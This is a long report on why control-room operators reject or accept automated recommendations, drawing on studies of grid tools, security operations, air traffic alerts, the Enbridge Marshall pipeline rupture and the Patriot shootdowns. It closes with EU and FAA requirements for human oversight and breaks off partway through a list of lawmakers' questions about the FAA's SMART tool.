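Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, instead removed the need for operators to approve each action. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes a tool called the Optimizer, which helps keep electricity generation and consumption in balance. When generation or consumption differs from the schedule, Swissgrid activates control energy by paying suppliers to raise or lower their output at short notice. Operators have to predict how much control energy they will need and choose the cheapest offers, but on a busy day they often have no time to analyse all the data.

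The Optimizer began as decision support, and the operators were sceptical. They had been activating control energy for decades and asked why a machine should do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took a lot of time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help operators use it more often, then automated it between January and May 2025. The software now decides how much control energy to activate and activates it automatically, while operators monitor the grid and regularly check the results. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it has moved from recommending an action to acting before operators check the decision, which is level 7 or above.

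The change solved the problem of low use by removing the operators' choice. They can no longer reject a bad recommendation before it takes effect, so safety depends on how quickly they notice and correct problems. This is more reasonable for control energy than for a switching plan that could cause a blackout. Swissgrid activates control energy routinely, which gives it many results to learn from, and operators can usually correct a small imbalance with another activation. But a faulty forecast could cause a series of similar errors before anyone reviews the results, and, as Bainbridge warned, operators will lose practice.

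Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, gives no figures for errors, savings or how often operators intervene. Steiner also does not say whether operators ignored the earlier version because they could not verify its advice, thought their own decisions were better, or found it too slow to use. While the Optimizer was still advisory, the project team aimed to make its usage rate as high as possible. Automation achieves that by definition, whether or not the software makes better decisions than the operators did.

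## Reasons operators give for rejecting advice

Usage records can show that operators ignored a tool, as at Swissgrid, but researchers usually have to ask the operators why. One of the most detailed answers comes from a study with a single participant. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT, a tool that recommends how to prevent the overloads and voltage problems that losing a power line or transformer would cause. ACAT compares the grid's current state with simulated stable states and works out the steps to reach one of them. It then uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to check that those steps would not cause new problems.

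The participant in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) was a research engineer, not an operator on duty. He had a doctorate in power systems, had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control-room operation. Over three part-days in a replica control room, he trained on a simulated grid and then solved seven scenarios, each with and without ACAT. He could test any plan in a second copy of the simulator before carrying it out. He completed a questionnaire and a short interview after each run, and another short interview at the end.

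He tended to disregard ACAT and rely on the operations manual and his own knowledge. His complaints were specific:

- ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate the advice before he could use it.
- It often recommended load shedding, which means cutting off customers' power. Operators treat this as a last resort, and he solved all seven scenarios without it.
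- It recommended increasing generation too rarely, and never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations.
- Its load-shedding advice left out information that an operator would need, such as the effect on reactive power, which helps determine voltage.
- He had not used it for long enough to know how reliable it was.

He also said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. Under the cost model, an operator in this position should ignore the software, because checking takes more effort than the advice is worth. His times partly support his claim. He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, though he met each scenario more than once and solved one of them from memory. In one case he took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without it, even though he had already solved the same problem at least a day earlier. He ran extra checks on the advice,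 and his final solution changed the grid about half as much as his first one had.

He probably lost little by this behaviour, which Wenskovitch and colleagues call disuse. In four of the seven scenarios, his final solution changed the grid more when he had ACAT. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports later experiments with operations engineering staff, which scored solutions by the cost and risk of the adjustments they required. People with an AI recommender did at least as well as people without it in 57% of scenarios. They did better than the recommender alone in 83%, which is a good reason not to follow its advice exactly.

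In the hardest scenario, the simulator could not calculate the effects of further failures, so the engineer lost his usual way of checking a plan. He trusted the manual much more than ACAT in this scenario, but he also did in most of the easier ones, when the simulator worked. Difficulty in checking the advice was therefore probably not the only reason he distrusted ACAT.

More practice might have helped with the engineer's last complaint. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training in which people sort examples of a model's right and wrong answers to learn where it fails. This would give operators some of the experience he lacked, if the examples resemble the cases they will face.

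### What space-surveillance operators want to see

Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, interviewed seven or eight people (the paper gives both numbers) about MACHINA, a system that schedules telescopes to track satellites and other objects in orbit. Three tested the system as part of its development. The others were future users, four of whom took part in a group interview.

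They wanted to know which objectives had produced a schedule, and to preview it before it ran. One complained that many observations failed for reasons users could not see. The group sketched a timeline showing completed observations in green, missed ones in red, and the weather at each telescope. An operator could use such a display to judge the system's record and its plan for the coming night.

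The operators also wanted to make some decisions themselves, even if the system's explanations were perfect. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one said. Operators may know about a political event or a change in their commander's intentions that is missing from the software's data. The objection is also about authority, because choosing which satellite matters most is a decision about the mission's goals.

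### Security staff and language models

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations about using language models in security operations centres. Only seven were analysts, and the rest were engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. Most interviewees wanted the models to assist people, and a majority rejected using the models for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks.

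Interviewees often complained that models lacked context. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Many interviewees also wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources so they could verify its assessment. Others doubted this would be enough, since sources can be unreliable and a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

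Another manager asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. Customers whose data attackers had encrypted would want someone to answer for it. One analyst feared that future colleagues would be unable to work without AI, much as people have stopped reading maps.

A study by Singh and others covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one centre sent to GPT-4 over ten months, about seven per analyst per month. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. One-off exchanges made up 41% of the conversations. Banstola and colleagues add that the analysts used the model to make sense of technical data but made the decisions themselves.

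An analyst can check an explanation of an unfamiliar command against the command itself and the rest of the evidence, but a verdict on the whole incident is harder to check. This may explain the pattern, but so might workplace rules or the model's lack of access to the centre's data. The queries don't show how often analysts acted on the answers. In their own study, Banstola and colleagues could at least compare the AI's drafts with the reports that analysts filed.

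### Which reasons better verification could address

The reasons fall into seven kinds, though one rejection may involve several of them.

| Reason | Example | What better verification could do |
|---|---|---|
| No visible evidence | Operators cannot see which objectives produced a telescope schedule | Address it directly |
| Missing local context | A model mistakes routine backups for data theft | Help operators notice what the software does not know |
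| Disagreement about goals | Operators want to set the priorities themselves | Make the disagreement clear, but not settle it |
| Fear of blame | A manager asks who answers for a model's mistake | Provide evidence to justify a decision, but not decide who is responsible |
| Poor fit with procedures | ACAT uses numbers instead of names and sheds load too readily | Little, unless the problem is only one of presentation |
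| Past false alarms | Security staff distrust tools with unreliable alarms | Make false alarms quicker to dismiss, but no less frequent |
| Threat to skill or status | An analyst expects colleagues to become dependent on AI | Very little |

Addressing an operator's reason for rejecting advice does not necessarily increase acceptance. If the backup alert showed where the data was going, an analyst could recognise the company's own backup server and reject the alert immediately. The analyst would save time, and the acceptance rate would stay the same or fall.

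Some problems of fit have simple solutions. If ACAT used substation names, operators could check its advice faster without any change to the advice. But developers would have to change ACAT's objectives to address how readily it recommends cutting off customers. Even if a simulation confirmed that load shedding would prevent an overload, the engineer would still prefer to raise generation.

Operators can also disagree with one another about goals. Thurner and colleagues interviewed one analyst who thought automatic responses were too risky and another who thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. These two could agree on the evidence about an account and still disagree about whether to lock it.

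False alarms are a more familiar reason for rejecting advice. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute security centres' low adoption of AI partly to unreliable alarms. Yet most of their own interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never learn of a missed attack. That preference makes sense when alarms are quick to check, but on a busy shift it could produce the same excess of alarms that discouraged people from using the earlier tools.

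More explanation may not help, even where missing evidence is the problem. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites research by Rastogi and others in which generic explanations often didn't meet the needs of analysts, who had many alerts and little time. They needed short explanations they could act on.

None of these studies measured how often each reason leads to a rejection, so they cannot show which reason matters most. The table shows only that better verification would do little to address several of these reasons.

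### Rejected suggestions in customer support

Research on customer support, which is not safety-critical, does include such a count. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI assistant that suggests the next step in a customer's case, such as sending a message, opening a form or closing the chat. Staff accept the suggestion or do something else.

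The researchers collected 9,370 rejections over four days and sorted them into seven groups by type of action. Reviewers examined 100 rejections from each group, and the researchers used these samples to estimate the reasons for all 9,370.

| Reason for rejection | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong | 43.2% |
| The suggestion was acceptable, but the worker preferred something else or took an optional step | 37.2% |
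| The assistant lacked an ability or information, such as access to a customer's image | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

Staff departed from many of the acceptable suggestions in small ways. They shortened a message, made it more polite, or followed another permitted procedure. Some opened an extra tab to check something before closing a chat, which the log recorded as a rejection even if they then closed the chat exactly as the assistant had suggested.

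A rejection therefore doesn't prove distrust, and treating it as proof that the assistant was wrong can do harm. When the researchers trained the assistant to prefer the workers' corrections to its own rejected suggestions, its accuracy on normal cases fell from 76% to about 69%. They think this was partly because many of the rejected suggestions had been acceptable, though the training data was also unusual in other ways.

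The 37.2% figure should not be applied to control rooms, because rewording a message takes seconds and staff can reject a good suggestion to make a slight improvement. A grid operator who rejects a sound plan may have to find another one before a line overloads. The reviewers also inferred the reasons from the record, without asking the workers. A worker who opened an extra tab may have distrusted the suggestion or been following a habit.

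### When stated reasons are unreliable

Operators who are asked why they acted may not know or admit the reason. The ACAT engineer gave his own performance the highest rating in every scenario, but some of his solutions left equipment outside its limits. In one run he found a complete solution in the test simulator, then carried out only part of it because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. He reported almost the same workload with and without ACAT, although his heart rate suggested that ACAT made several scenarios more demanding. Heart-rate data from one person is hard to interpret, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about his other answers.

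People may also describe how they ought to work rather than how they do. Most interviewees in Thurner and colleagues' study stressed the need to verify a model's output, but a few admitted that they did not always do so. The researchers warn that others may have exaggerated how carefully they check. People may similarly under-report fear for their status, because it is easier to tell a researcher that a tool lacks context than that it makes them feel less important.

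Operators' opinions of a source can also differ from their behaviour. Air traffic controllers rated solutions attributed to humans more highly than those attributed to automation, but accepted both equally readily.

Many respondents were judging systems they had never used. Most of the people interviewed about MACHINA were future users of a system still in development. Thurner and colleagues separated claims based on experience from expectations. Almost all their interviewees mentioned giving models access to relevant documents as a way to reduce errors, but only one reported using this method. Expectations can still indicate what operators would need before trying a tool, but not what they would do after using it for a month.

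Thurner and colleagues excluded three volunteers who had no experience with language models. This was sensible for their purposes, but it may have removed people who reject the technology altogether.

Questionnaires are often not detailed enough to distinguish operators' reasons for rejecting advice. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 studies in detail and found that only 11 involved users. Twelve of the 25 addressed trust, but researchers seldom measured it rigorously. Some only asked people to rate their trust in the AI's suggestions. A low rating doesn't show whether an operator doubts the data, dislikes the goal or fears being blamed.

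Borovkov and colleagues suggest standard reason codes for rejections. In a control room, an operator who rejects advice could choose "unsafe", "missing information" or "prefer another plan" while the reason is still fresh. Researchers could then compare the stated reason with what the operator had checked and with an independent judgement of the advice. During an emergency, the operator may have no time to choose a code, so this step would have to wait.

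## Alert records and accident investigations

Operators often blame false alarms for their distrust of a tool, but they may not act as they say. Records of alerts from real operations can help show whether frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore true ones (the cry-wolf effect).

### Conflict alerts in US air traffic control

In the US, a program called Conflict Alert warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains that the program projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead. If the projected paths come too close, the labels of both aircraft flash on the controller's screen. The program does not use flight plans, so it can raise an alert about an aircraft that is due to turn away.

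In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond less often or more slowly to true ones, which suggests that false alerts had not made them indifferent. Their aircraft also did not come too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

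This evidence is valuable because it comes from real traffic, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect. Controllers at all five might also have responded better if false alerts had been rarer. The early responses suggest that the effect may be weak here because controllers are already watching the aircraft and can check an alert with a glance at the radar screen.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) used voice recordings to examine what controllers told pilots around the time of 607 conflict alerts. Controllers handling cruising traffic did not respond to 62% of their alerts, and those handling traffic near airports did not respond to 44%. About two-thirds of the responses came before the alert.

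These controllers often had good reasons not to respond, although a log would make them look careless. Of the aircraft involved in alerts during cruising flight, 52% had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace. Many other alerts were too brief to be useful. A controller needs at least 20 seconds to recognise a problem, speak to the pilot and see the aircraft respond, but 31% of the alerts for cruising traffic lasted 12 seconds or less.

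Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, correct by the software's rules but of no use to the controller. Their estimate is higher than the 47% in the later study partly because it includes alerts about real conflicts that controllers had already dealt with. The two studies may share some data, since Wickens commented on the earlier analysis.

None of the 311 unanswered conflict alerts led to an operational error, such as a controller letting aircraft come too close. With a sample of this size, though, the true rate of errors among unanswered alerts could be as high as about one in a hundred. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had already found 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers missed an alert or did not act on it properly. These findings are compatible, because nearly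 all unanswered alerts can be harmless even if a few precede an accident.

Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers. They recommend a snooze function that brings back a silenced alert if the situation gets worse, and alerts that become more prominent as the danger grows. Their records show that nuisance alerts are common, but not that controllers have become less sensitive to real ones.

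### False alerts elsewhere

False alerts can be far more common than this. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, and experts judged 313 of them false. One cause was that the system incorrectly combined position data from different sensors. At about one alert a day, checking each one takes little time, but controllers almost never see a real one. According to the paper, controllers may also start to disregard other warnings, such as those for aircraft flying too low, if they sound the same as conflict alerts.

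Controllers can find a tool's alerts distracting and still use the tool. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, gave eight controllers an unreliable version of a tool that looks for conflicts further ahead. The controllers complained that its many yellow alerts distracted them, but they used the tool when it was on the radar controller's own screen, and it improved their performance.

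Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies of imperfect automation and estimated that an aid starts to improve performance when it is right about 65% of the time, with a plausible range of 39% to 72%. The accuracy of the FAA's tool was above that range when they counted many cases in which it had correctly given no alert, and below it when they counted none. Most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, so a tool can score highly by giving no alert in easy cases.

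Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen gained little from alerts that were mostly false. The false alarms may have led them to disregard the alerts (a cry-wolf effect), but the trial did not vary the false-alarm rate, so it cannot show whether fewer false alarms would have helped.

### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

Oil pipeline operators cannot check an alarm by looking at the pipe, which may be underground and thousands of kilometres away. On 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The operators, in Edmonton, Canada, did not discover the rupture for more than 17 hours. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs what happened.

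Enbridge's leak detection software compared the measured flow of oil with the flow it calculated, and raised an alarm when too much oil was missing. An analyst then interpreted the alarm for the operator. Alarms often had a harmless cause called column separation, in which the pressure falls so low that some of the oil vaporises and forms a bubble in the pipe. This makes the software's calculations unreliable.

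Oil escaping through a hole also leaves a void in the pipe, so a rupture can look like column separation on the screen. The analysts could therefore have correctly identified a void but mistaken its cause.

| Michigan time | What happened | How staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 pm | The pipe ruptured in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms about pressure and a pump station appeared almost at once. | Effects of the shutdown |
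| By 6:03 pm | The software raised its most serious leak alarm, which cleared within minutes because the oil had stopped flowing. | Column separation |
| 4:04 to 5:03 am | Staff restarted the line. Leak alarms returned, and the pressure leaving the Marshall pump station never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. | Column separation, after oil had drained to lower parts of the line |
| 7:20 to 7:52 am | Staff restarted the line again. More leak alarms appeared, and the pressure never exceeded 4 pounds per square inch. | Column separation |
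| 10:16 am | A shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager thought not and was content for them to restart it. | A computer or instrument fault |
| 11:17 am | A gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek. | Staff closed the valves within minutes |

The pressure at Marshall was 486 pounds per square inch just before the rupture. Staff pumped oil for only about an hour and a half during the two restarts, but this accounted for 81% of the 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) that escaped. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

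In 1991, Enbridge staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for over an hour. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. This rule should have limited the damage at Marshall in 2010, but by then, according to one operator, staff were used to exceeding the limit. During the first restart at Marshall, a shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe.

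The operator on the night shift suspected a leak. During the first restart, he told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained or it was leaking. The colleague also suspected a leak and later told investigators that he had raised it with the shift leaders and the analyst. But the analyst called the alarms "false", and an on-call supervisor approved the second restart. Afterwards the operator said that something about it felt wrong.

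### What the pipeline staff could have checked

Staff could have tested the analyst's explanation without relying on the leak detection software:

- **Terrain:** Column separation usually occurs where a pipe climbs, but the land around Marshall was fairly flat.
- **Past alarms:** Staff had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to column separation since July 2009, and none of them came from near Marshall.
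- **Missing oil:** Near the end of the first restart, oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons in almost an hour. One company procedure told operators to treat a gap of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.
- **People nearby:** Enbridge had a maintenance crew in Marshall, and residents had been phoning the emergency services about a strong smell since 9:25 pm.

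The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control centre had tried to get information from Marshall. Instead, the control centre staff took the lack of phone calls as a sign that nothing was wrong. Firefighters had investigated the smell, but they were looking for a gas leak and did not find one.

Nobody checked, although there was enough time. The line was idle for ten hours overnight, as planned, and a phone call to the maintenance crew would have taken minutes. In the cost model, *c* was tiny compared with the possible loss.

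A more convincing explanation is that nobody was clearly responsible for checking whether there was a leak. At least one operator and one shift leader had not been trained to use the leak detection software, and the training simulators did not include its alarms. Operators therefore depended on the analyst. But analysts were instructed to report that the software was unreliable if it showed column separation, and to leave the decision to the operator. The night analyst told investigators that it was the operator's job to look at the pressures and decide whether there was a leak. In the control room, "unreliable" had become "false", which implied that someone had already checked.

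The shift change removed another chance to notice the problem. The night operator and one of the shift leaders said that nobody had told them about the alarms during the shutdown. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information but did not require them to write it down.

Frequent harmless alarms also made the mistake easier. The night analyst said that column separation accounted for about three in five calls during a typical shift. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Kuprewicz estimates that 99 in 100 alarms are false, though this is an opinion, not a measurement. Even if the estimate is right for a single alarm, it is a poor guide when alarms repeat, there is almost no pressure and a large amount of oil is missing.

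Staff could have verified the warning, which was correct, but they rejected it and accepted a colleague's wrong explanation without checking it. The accident therefore does not fit the pattern in this report's title, of operators rejecting recommendations they cannot verify.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three people. In both cases, people accepted a wrong classification from software. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A crew that waits to confirm an anti-radiation missile risks being hit, because the missile may be aimed at the crew's own radar.

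A crew has 10 to 60 seconds to confirm a launch, work out where a missile will land and identify the target, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). This is a general figure, so the crews in the two shootdowns may have had more or less time.

According to the slides, crews could send an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They could also look at the target's flight history or get information from other sources, such as radar planes. But the Defense Science Board found that the electronic identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. MIT Technology Review reports that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes, which were tracking friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore make every available check and still get no useful answer.

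The Defense Science Board also criticised how the Patriot system worked. It was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

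Training had also left crews less able to question the software. According to an army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened, much as Bainbridge predicted for people who supervise automation.

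The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they also had better information. A crew that distrusts the software but cannot identify the target may hesitate to fire at a real missile. The existing system had worked well against missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success in nine engagements. The board therefore also recommended repairing the identification system and giving battery crews better information about other aircraft.

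Automation bias probably contributed to the shootdowns, but the Defense Science Board warns that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. It is unclear whether a more sceptical crew with the same information would have held fire.

### Überlingen and advice that pilots must follow

It is sometimes safer to follow a machine without checking. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that communicates with the systems on nearby aircraft. If a collision seems imminent, it issues an instruction to climb or descend.

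On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, the jet's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the cargo plane's system told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

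International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller gives a contradictory instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. One reason is that pilots usually have well under a minute to avoid the other aircraft, and Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which an exchange between a controller and a pilot about a manoeuvre took almost 11 seconds.

An even stronger reason to follow the advice is that the two aircraft's systems coordinate it. If one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. A pilot who overrides the advice, even after careful thought, may fly into the path of a pilot who is following it. The advice is safest when each crew can rely on the other to follow it.

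Controllers also cannot easily check the advice, because radar positions can be several seconds old and controllers may not know what the system has told the pilots. *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009) describes an experiment in which 30 European controllers watched traffic replays with this advice on their screens. Most expected the display to reduce contradictory instructions. It helped them remember what the system had advised, but did not improve their understanding of how the conflict would develop. Most also wanted the display to be for information only, without giving them new duties.

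Under the cost model, accepting the recommendation is better than checking it here, because an unnecessary climb is usually a small problem, while a delay can be fatal. Engineers can also do the checking in advance, using a huge number of simulated encounters.

Few recommendations in other operations centres meet these conditions. A grid operator who rejects a switching plan does not usually interfere with anyone carrying out the other half of it. The operator may also have an hour to decide and may know about a fault that is missing from the software's data. Requiring operators always to follow such software would remove a useful check without improving coordination.

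### What accident reports can and cannot establish

Accident investigators can establish the order of events and what evidence was available. At Marshall, alarm logs, pressure readings and recorded phone calls gave them more detail than any questionnaire could have, and they were able to show that evidence of the missing oil was available before the second restart.

But an accident report cannot show how often the same behaviour is harmless or even helpful. In 2010, Enbridge's analysts averaged 1.6 to 4.2 calls about alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If three in five involved column separation, staff would have accepted that explanation hundreds of times a year, probably correctly in almost every case, but the investigation concentrates on the night when it was wrong. To judge the habit, researchers would also need to know how many unnecessary shutdowns it had prevented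 and whether a quick check could have prevented them just as well.

Readers of accident reports are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning its outcome. A pressure of zero looks decisive to someone who knows that the pipe had broken, but the staff had other explanations. The rupture happened during a shutdown, when pressures change anyway. Another pump station was closed for an inspection, so the operator expected a difficult restart. The leak detection software also had the wrong settings for that station, which produced extra signs of column separation.

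Judging decisions by the rules that already existed and the doubts people expressed at the time can limit hindsight bias. By this standard, the criticism of the restarts at Marshall is well founded. The ten-minute rule was almost 20 years old, and two operators suspected a leak before anyone had found the oil. The staff are harder to blame for misreading the first alarms, which appeared during the shutdown and then cleared.

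### From fixed rules to learning systems

The software in these cases followed rules that engineers had written, so its false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how accurate a system that learns from data would be. A learning system might recognise planned turns or harmless pressure changes and raise far fewer false alarms. But it may fail in situations its developers did not think to test, and may behave differently after an update, so the exemption for collision-avoidance advice does not automatically extend to it.

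The human problems are more likely to persist. Staff will still have to notice a rare real alarm among many harmless ones, and a second person will still be a poor check if they rely on the first person's interpretation. Nobody at Enbridge phoned the maintenance crew, and better software would not have changed that.

A learning system could make one of these problems worse. Column separation was a specific explanation, so staff could have tested it against the terrain and the amount of missing oil. If an operator dismisses an alarm because "the model sometimes gets confused", that explanation is much harder to disprove because it fits any alarm.

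## Legal and regulatory requirements for human oversight

Regulators often respond to the risk of unpredictable software by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

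The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely.

Organisations that use such a system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

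Article 14 clearly gives operators a right to override advice, but it is less clear whether it gives them a way to verify it. In the invented example of the grid tool that recommended splitting a substation, the developers could supply a manual on the optimiser's limitations and a button to reject the plan, and the operator would still have no sign that line C's limit was out of date. Such oversight is arguably ineffective, but Gaube and colleagues note that compliance is hard to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly criticises governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but saying little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

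Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since students who had learned about it still followed 43% of an aid's wrong directives.

### Which operations centres the Act covers

| Operations centre | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Yes, to AI that classifies calls or sets priorities for sending help |
| Power grids | Yes, if the AI is a safety component in managing the electricity supply |
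| Air traffic control | Not directly, but EU aviation rules must take its requirements into account |
| Cybersecurity | Generally not, because AI used solely for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component |
| Industrial plants | Only in some cases, such as safety components in gas or water supply |

The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen and the Swedish ambulance tool fall under the first row. TenneT's GridOptions is harder to classify. It helps prevent overloads, but it plans the next day's switching and operators still run their usual safety calculations, so a fault in the tool might not endanger anyone.

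These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency calls and electricity supply. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any operations centre. Tools already in use when the duties take effect will mostly be exempt until their developers change the design significantly, although public authorities have a final deadline to comply.

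### Guidance for aviation, grids and nuclear plants

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that separates AI assistance from human-AI teaming. An assistant supports a person who makes the decision. In teaming, the AI can also make decisions and act on them while a person directs or supervises it. EASA expects developers to provide explanations that suit the user's needs and the time available, and to indicate how reliable the output is. In teaming, the system should also be able to prompt the user to cross-check a decision that procedures require someone to validate.

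This comes closer to addressing verification than Article 14 does, because it covers when the user needs the information. But even a timely explanation may not help the user check the advice.

The most relevant requirements for grid control rooms are older than current AI tools. In North America, mandatory reliability standards require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid, including the effects of possible failures, at least every 30 minutes. Control rooms must also have procedures for showing operators the quality of their real-time data. Operators therefore have much of what they need to check a switching plan. But the standards do not require recommendations to come with a simulation of their effects, or to arrive early enough for the operator to run one.

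Nuclear regulators put more weight on testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing control-room designs includes a final validation in which crews work through realistic simulator scenarios, some with failed instruments or displays. The designers have to show that the crew and equipment together keep the plant safe. This does not guarantee that crews can verify each piece of advice either, but crews using a tool they could not check would probably run into problems if the scenarios included wrong advice from a tool that otherwise seemed to be working.

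### SMART: an AI tool for managing air traffic flow

On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration began using an AI tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), in managing traffic above three Washington-area airports. There was little published evidence about how well people can oversee it. Air Space Intelligence is developing SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

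SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to flight schedules and routes. According to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, specialists study SMART's displays and send a recommendation to the FAA's national command centre. The centre passes it to local air traffic facilities, where leaders can accept or decline it.

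This is a different job from keeping individual aircraft apart. SMART advises on how many flights should use an airport or a route later on, whereas Conflict Alert concerns two particular aircraft. *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) quotes the FAA as saying that SMART will "identify potential conflicts before they occur", which sounds like a description of Conflict Alert. If SMART's advice is bad, flights may be late or congestion may move to another sector, where controllers still have to separate the aircraft. The possible loss is usually smaller, though an overloaded sector makes controllers' mistakes more likely.

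FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford predicts the tool will be "transformational", according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. In the same newspaper's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy calls it essentially "dumb AI" and stresses that controllers remain in charge.

Duffy's description is a weak safety argument. The aid that led students to press the wrong buttons in Skitka's experiment was very simple, and so was Enbridge's rule that missing oil usually meant column separation.

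### Why lawmakers asked for a pause

Twenty-five members of Congress wrote to the FAA on 9 October, asking it to stop using SMART until it had answered their questions (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They worried about automation bias among overworked controllers in a region where a mid-air collision had killed 67 people in January 2025.

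One of the signatories, Don Beyer, had seemed partly reassured a week earlier by a conversation with Bedford (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

Several of the letter's questions would help to establish whether anyone can oversee the tool:

- How did the FAA validate SMART's accuracy, including in severe weather and with degraded data?
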